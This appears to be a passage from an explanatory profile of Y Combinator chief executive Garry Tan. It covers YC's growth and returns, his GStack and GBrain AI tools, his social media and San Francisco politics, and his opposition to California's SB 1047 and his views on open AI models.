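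Tan also argues that AI makes startups smaller and faster. In an August 2026 conversation with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Z Potentials published in Chinese as *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan* (2026), he described companies in which two or three people, using hundreds of AI agents or instruction files, went from nothing to $15 million in annual recurring revenue in about four months. Such companies are exceptional even at YC. According to lobstercap's *YC’s Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, 14 of about 200 startups in the winter 2026 batch had reached $1 million by Demo Day. But that was three times as many as in the previous batch, and average growth was 14% a week, the fastest in YC's history and enough to multiply revenue almost fivefold in 12 weeks. The median team in the summer batch had two people.

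Some of this revenue comes from other YC startups. Three quarters of the startups in YC's 2023 batches became customers of Vanta, a compliance company that went through YC, and about half of every batch banks with Mercury, whose founder is also a YC alumnus. These sales help a startup get started, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers outside YC, because YC startups are often spending money they have just raised from investors.

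### GStack and GBrain

Tan largely stopped programming after 2013 and started again in January 2026, using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. On 12 March he released GStack, a free set of instruction files that make Claude Code take on the roles of a software team, such as product manager, engineering manager and tester. GStack grew out of recordings of YC's office hours. Tan noticed that partners kept asking certain questions to make founders more ambitious, and he wrote these up as instructions for the AI. He had Claude tone them down by 90% before publishing, because with the full version the AI tended to tell people they should definitely apply to YC.

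GBrain, released a few weeks later, gives an AI agent a memory. It read 18 years of Tan's notes, emails and calendar entries, mapped the people he had met and looked up what they were doing now. Tan built it from the research component of Garry's List, his AI-assisted news project. He wants people to own such agents instead of renting them from large companies, though he says using them as heavily as he does costs $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

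Tan's claims about his own output attracted more argument than the tools did. In an early version of GStack's introduction, he claimed to have written more than 600,000 lines of code in 60 days, working part-time while he ran YC. In a later version, *gstack* (Tan, 2026), he conceded that AI inflates raw line counts and switched to "logical" lines, which are meant to correct for that. By this measure, he wrote 11,417 lines a day in 2026, about 810 times the 14 a day he wrote in 2013. He told Rubin that he would do about 100 times as much coding as in the whole of 2013, and in August he said that anyone could now be worth 400 of their former selves.

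The 810-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of 2013 as the baseline, when Tan was a full-time YC partner and programmed on the side. The same output would be 114 times that of a programmer who wrote 100 logical lines a day. Tan says what matters is what he shipped, which he lists as three services and more than 40 features in 60 days. That is a lot for someone with another job, but at his stated pace it took up to 17,000 lines per feature, which suggests that even logical lines overstate the work.

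The sharpest criticism came after Tan quoted a friend, a company's chief technology officer, in a post. The friend called GStack "god mode" because it had found a security flaw his team had probably missed, and bet that more than 90% of new code projects would use it. AIChief's *Garry Tan's Claude Code setup* quotes a founder who replied that Tan should be embarrassed and that, if the story was true, the company should fire Tan's friend. Other critics called GStack a folder of prompts. speedy_devv (2026), in *How Garry Tan (YC CEO) Uses Claude Code*, thought both sides were partly right. GStack is a set of written instructions, but by Tan's count 30,000 people were using it every day in May, so many programmers evidently found it useful.

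### Whether size and AI have been good for YC

Tan argues that nobody can tell in advance which startups will matter, so YC should fund every good founder it can find. He cites a group of scientists from US national laboratories who want to build fusion reactors in space. They raised $4 million or $5 million after YC, and Tan thinks they would have had almost no chance of raising it otherwise. Altman told Axios that the people who complain about batch sizes want to boast of having been to Harvard. Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch and later a visiting partner at YC, makes a similar argument about which fields YC should fund. He disliked cryptocurrency but thinks YC was right to fund it because able people wanted to work on it.

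Critics reply that the best founders now go elsewhere. Ali Partovi, who runs Neo, a much smaller rival, describes it as the selective programme for top technical talent "that YC once was". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Newcomer reported that Tan was defending YC against accusations that it had lost its appeal to elite founders. Partovi had compared YC's ratio of founders to mentors unfavourably with Neo's. Tan called it slander to say that YC gave no personalised advice, and asked whether Neo's part-time mentors would still be there in five years.

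YC's numbers offer some support for both men's views. Each partner had about 19 startups in the winter 2024 batch and about 15 in summer 2026, so founders should get more attention during the programme. But each partner now takes on about 50 new startups a year, up from 37, and Tan wants partners to guide their startups for life. Unless YC keeps adding partners, its older startups will get less of the partners' time.

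Another complaint is that the startups look alike. Investors use the term "ChatGPT wrapper" for a product that adds little to someone else's AI model. Renbarger (2026), in *SCOOP*, found fewer of them in winter 2026 than a couple of years before. Tan says that many applicants have the same ideas, and that YC's first task is to move them to ideas that are more their own.

PearAI, a startup in the fall 2024 batch, admitted that its code editor was a copy of an open-source one made by Continue, another YC company, and that it had put its own licence on the code. A few months later, YC deleted posts promoting Optifye.ai, which sold software for monitoring factory workers, after a demonstration video showed a supervisor berating a worker for low output. Two bad cases among hundreds of startups are weak evidence about the rest, but the PearAI case suggests that YC's partners were not screening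 closely for originality.

YC's results do not show that growth has lowered the quality of its startups, but they mostly concern startups it chose before Tan took over. Fast Company reported in 2024 that 5.5% of YC's startups had become unicorns, at least twice the rate of rival accelerators and close to Tan's estimate of 5.4% for the much smaller batches of 2010 to 2015. By 2026 The VC Corner gave YC's rate as 4.5%, but this does not prove a decline in quality. YC had funded 4,500 startups by early 2024 and 5,600 by 2026, so both rates imply about 250 unicorns. Most of the roughly 1,100 startups added in between were too young to have become one. Starcloud, the fastest YC startup to reach a $1 billion valuation, took 17 months from Demo Day.

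Investors have done well from the older batches. According to figures from Tan cited by The VC Corner, the median investor who backed at least three companies at each Demo Day from 2018 to 2020 had holdings and payouts worth five times the money invested, although the holdings include unsold shares. Later investors have paid much more. Temkin and Davis reported in *VCs identify 11 standout startups from Y Combinator's Spring 2026 Demo Day* that several startups were valued at more than $175 million. If such a company becomes a unicorn, worth $1 billion, an investor who bought at $175 million makes less than six times the investment before dilution, compared with 67 times for one who bought at $15 million. Demo Day investors could therefore earn lower returns even if YC produces more unicorns than ever.

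## YouTube, X and public positions on politics and AI

### YouTube and X

Tan began posting on YouTube around 2019, while he was running Initialized. In early 2021, on the live audio app Clubhouse, the YouTube star Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, told him that his titles and thumbnails were "garbage". Tan said the criticism helped him make changes. In 2022 he told The Information that the channel had grown from about 5,000 subscribers at the time of that conversation to about 212,000. Coinbase's stock market listing, which brought him a good deal of press coverage in the same period, may also have contributed to the growth. At the time of the 2022 interview, he also had more than 240,000 followers on Twitter, now X.

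Tan's videos about refusing Thiel's cheque and funding Coinbase each draw a lesson from a personal story and have a very large sum in the title. Video also matters to YC's business. In May 2024 he told the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., that YC was really "a media and events business" that made its money by taking equity. At the same event, Ximena Gates of the Washington startup BuildWithin told him that YC's videos had been her entire education as a founder.

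### San Francisco politics

Tan calls himself a moderate Democrat. He began giving money to housing campaigners in 2015 and became more active during the pandemic. He argues that a two-bedroom apartment in San Francisco costs $6,000 or $7,000 a month because the city refuses to build, and that some of the officials responsible are homeowners who gain from the shortage. He gave $20,000 to the campaign to recall three school board members and at least $100,000 to the campaign to recall Chesa Boudin, the district attorney. Voters removed all four in 2022. Tan blamed Boudin for attacks on elderly Asian Americans, and the school board for keeping algebra out of middle schools. In May 2024 he said his political giving totaled less than $300,000, though press reports two months earlier had put it at about $400,000.

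In January 2024 Tan posted on X naming seven of the city's supervisors, the members of its governing board, and telling them to "die slow". The words came from a Tupac Shakur song. Supervisors received death threats afterwards, and police took several reports. Tan deleted the post and apologised. He has also blocked tens of thousands of accounts on X, including journalists and public figures who had never interacted with him.

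A year later he left the board of GrowSF, a local political group, to spend more time on startups, AI and Washington. He returned to local politics in February 2026 with Garry's List, a political nonprofit and blog with its own campaign fund. Gazetteer SF's *Into the Garryverse* (2026) reports that the fund opposed Proposition D, the city's "Overpaid CEO" tax, which failed in June. Tan has also attacked Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman, for supporting taxes on wealth and unrealised gains. Finviz's *Y Combinator's Garry Tan warns Ro Khanna's policies could destroy California startups* quotes his warning that destroying the state's startups would set American innovation back by a decade. He had warned of the same setback when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

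Many young founders admire Tan's combative manner and treat him as a big brother. After someone attacked a tech founder with a pipe, the San Francisco Standard called Tan "the Dork Knight" because founders kept asking him for help, and he briefly used the name on X. Eddie Kim, who wrote the Gazetteer SF profile, finds him bold but naive, and says he moves quickly from one cause to the next. Kim paid $50 to watch Tan interview Governor Gavin Newsom in June 2026. He expected an argument because Tan had criticised the state's spending in a February post on X, but Newsom spoke for minutes at a time while Tan nodded. Voters agreed with Tan on both recalls and on Proposition D, as his supporters can point out, but critics can point to the threats that followed his post.

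### Accelerationism and little tech

Tan set out his general view of technology at the end of his October 2023 talk at Stanford. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then on trial for fraud. He had been the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some of its members choose high-paying work so they can give more away. Tan said YC had seen a generation of founders try to get rich "by hook or by crook" and do good later. He told the students to work directly on problems they cared about. "What we do need though is accelerationism", he said, meaning that people who can build technology should use it to bring about human abundance sooner.

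Tan's criticism of effective altruism in the Stanford eCorner recording is about careers. He does not discuss whether AI is dangerous or how governments should regulate it. But effective altruists also fund much of the research and campaigning on AI risk, and his dislike of the movement carried over into that debate.

He gave his views on AI policy in Washington the following May. YC had hired Luther Lowe as its head of public policy and had held a conference there called RemedyFest, where the main speakers included Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator. Tan said that members of Congress often heard from large technology companies but hardly ever from "little tech", his name for startups as a political interest.

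Tan's main fear was that a few AI models would dominate and their owners would charge everyone else for access. He contrasted open platforms, which let other companies build businesses on them, with closed ones. SpaceX was an open platform in this sense, because Astranis, a YC satellite company, could buy launches from it even though the two might compete. His example of a closed platform was Apple's Siri, which had stayed poor while AI improved elsewhere. Tan said he would rather have 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than ten worth a trillion each. Both add up to $10 trillion, so his concern was who owns the wealth and who gets to compete.

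Tan accepted that AI probably carried risks of bioterrorism and cyberattack, but he feared that rules aimed at "a sci-fi concern" not yet "present at hand" would produce the monopoly he wanted to avoid. He did not rule out that concern, and he expected AI models to exceed average human IQ within a few years, which would leave little time to prepare if it proved real.

Asked about responsible AI, Tan said that regulation was "likely necessary". He supported the work of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology and large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. He also praised the approach of Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, and thought it was probably good that some leading AI labs were public benefit corporations, companies whose charters give them a purpose besides profit. He said the bad version of regulation was coming out of California.

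### The fight over SB 1047

The most important of the California bills was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them before release, protect them from theft and be able to shut them down. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that developers would also have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules for up to 10% of the model's training cost, plus punitive damages.

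The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In June, YC sent a letter opposing it, signed by about 140 AI startups in fields including healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Lowe said the letter had "bubbled up from our community of founders" in under 48 hours, as *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. But Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who opposed the bill, later thanked Tan in *A victory for innovation and open source* for having "organized" YC against it. Both descriptions may be fair, since founders could have wanted a letter and YC's leaders could have organised it.

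Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the letter's central argument, that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Wiener answered on 1 July with an open letter to YC and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024).

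| YC's objection | Wiener's reply |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake is not a crime |
| Developers would be liable for what others did with their models | Injured people can already sue any developer. Under the bill only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected safety and a catastrophe followed |
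| AI companies would leave California | The bill applies to any developer doing business in California, wherever it is based |
| Courts could apply the bill to ordinary software, such as Google's search algorithm | The bill applies only to models above two very high thresholds |
| A "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open-source AI | Developers need to be able to shut down only the copies they control |
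| The computing threshold will go out of date | Officials could revise it from 2027 |

Wiener was right to dispute YC's most alarming claim, which was about developers going to jail. The bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but a wrong prediction is not perjury. Lawmakers softened the criminal provisions later that summer. Even From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, part of a campaign against the bill, acknowledged the change. YC was also wrong that companies outside California would escape the rules.

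Wiener made a small mistake of his own when he wrote to YC that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". Its title contained almost the same phrase, and the bill created a Frontier Model Division, which he mentioned in the same letter. But the bill's duties applied to "covered models", which it defined by cost and computing power, so YC's example of Google's search algorithm was still far-fetched.

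Wiener also complained that YC had offered no detailed alternative, though it was among the first organisations he had consulted in 2023. YC called for a "more balanced approach" but, by Wiener's account, had not sent him amendments. It did let him make his case at its headquarters on 25 July, where he spoke to a sceptical crowd before Ng did.

Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reports that Tan responded on X that summer to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things." He did not address the bill's contents. The bill's supporters also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers.

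Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Ng, Newsom wrote that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

### What the bill would have required of a YC startup

A typical YC startup would have had no duties under SB 1047. After Wiener amended it in June, the bill applied to a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. YC's $500,000 and the $2.2 million a median startup now raises around Demo Day, even if spent entirely on training one model, would be less than 3% of the cost threshold. Most of YC's AI startups build products on other companies' models. A startup that adapted (fine-tuned) an existing model would have had duties only if it used what Wiener called "massive amounts of compute".

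YC had better grounds for concern about the version the Senate passed in May, which had no cost threshold and also applied to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As computing became cheaper and methods improved, the bill could have covered much smaller developers. Wiener later removed the performance test and added the $100 million threshold, which officials could not lower.

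The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly. Many of them rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The largest in July 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold, so its successor might well have exceeded both limits. Meta would then have had to give assurances about versions modified by others, and researchers had already shown that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards. Meta's lawyers might have decided that the only safe course was to stop releasing large models openly. Understanding AI thought Wiener had narrowed the bill in important ways but still considered this a real danger.

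Whether that would have been a bad result depends on how dangerous the models are. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that if the law stopped such a release, the release should have been stopped. Understanding AI replied that someone can turn a truck into a bomb, but nobody would require manufacturers to certify that no customer ever will. Trucks are useful, and large models may likewise prevent more cyberattacks than they cause. That reply works for ordinary crime but is much weaker for biological weapons, because one successful attack could outweigh a great many benefits. Tan himself had named bioterrorism as a likely risk.

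Startups would also have gained something from the bill. It would have created CalCompute, a public computing service offering startups and researchers cheap access to the hardware AI needs, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an amendment that year limited the bill's main duties to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Lawmakers were evidently willing to add that kind of protection, and YC could have asked for it in 2024.

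### Open models and the pace of change

Tan has since become more enthusiastic about AI, but he expects society to change slowly. In Barron's video interview *Y Combinator CEO on How AI is Changing What Startups Build*, he described himself as "AI-pilled" and explained why he remains optimistic despite the risks. In August 2026 he told Andreessen Horowitz that a large-scale transformation might take 20 years because of inertia in governments and big companies, according to Z Potentials. *AI颠覆没那么快，官僚体系会拖慢它20年*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that he counted regulation among the things slowing AI down and saw the slow pace as a reason for optimism.

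Accelerationists don't usually find delay reassuring. If people benefit from time to adapt, some delay is worthwhile, and the disagreement with supporters of safety rules becomes one about which delays are useful. Tan's 20-year figure also refers to how quickly institutions adopt AI, and a criminal who wants its help with a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for them.

Tan took his strongest position on open models at YC's Demo Day on 10 September 2026. Days earlier, the NSA, FBI and CISA had warned that Chinese companies appeared to be distilling American models on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026) reports that Tan, asked what he would do about distillation, said "nothing". He argued that companies had built the leading models on public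 human knowledge, so the models should be a public good. He thought labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic should protect their lead through pricing, not regulation.

It is hard to see how pricing would work, because a company that distils a model buys its outputs like any other customer. Unless the lab can tell which customers are copying its model, it would have to raise prices for everyone, including YC's startups. Open release also makes it harder to control the two dangers Tan accepted in 2024, because a lab can refuse to serve a suspicious customer but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

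### Competition or self-interest

The main evidence that Tan is protecting competition is that he worries about dominant companies in general, not only in AI. He has criticised Microsoft for favouring its own products on Windows and Apple for keeping Siri closed. Many others share his fear that AI rules would favour large companies. Goldman notes that many people were suspicious when Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in 2023, because OpenAI could afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals could not. Lina Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, and had no shares in startups to protect. She told the July 2024 event at YC that open-weight models help small companies compete.

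YC's support for Khan is probably the best evidence that Tan means what he says about competition. Under her, the commission challenged several acquisitions by large technology companies. Selling to such companies, as Tan did with Posterous, is one of the main ways startups repay their investors, so an investor who cared only about returns would have wanted a more lenient regulator.

One reason to think Tan is protecting YC's investments is that YC takes at least 7% of every startup it funds. About half of its startups were working on AI in 2024, as were 149 of the 196 that presented in September 2026. YC would own shares in many of Tan's 10,000 billion-dollar companies, but perhaps in none of the ten trillion-dollar ones. Cheap open models would also lower its startups' costs. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed SB 1047, said that venture capitalists would probably have opposed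 the bill "irrespective of its content".

Many large technology companies fought SB 1047 alongside YC, which is also a problem for Tan's argument. If the bill had protected the largest developers from competition, they should have welcomed it. They may have opposed it because of the cost, and a law can burden large companies while also harming small ones. Still, YC opposed the bill in defense of little tech, even though the bill's direct costs would have fallen on big tech.

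Tan's interests and principles mostly favour the same positions, so his opposition to SB 1047 cannot show which matters more to him. He does not oppose all AI regulation. He partly supported President Biden's executive order, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that YC criticised in its letter. He has been most willing to support standards, voluntary work and federal action, and most opposed to rules that make developers legally responsible for harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Hendrycks had warned that this could happen and had given it as a reason to put safety testing into law.
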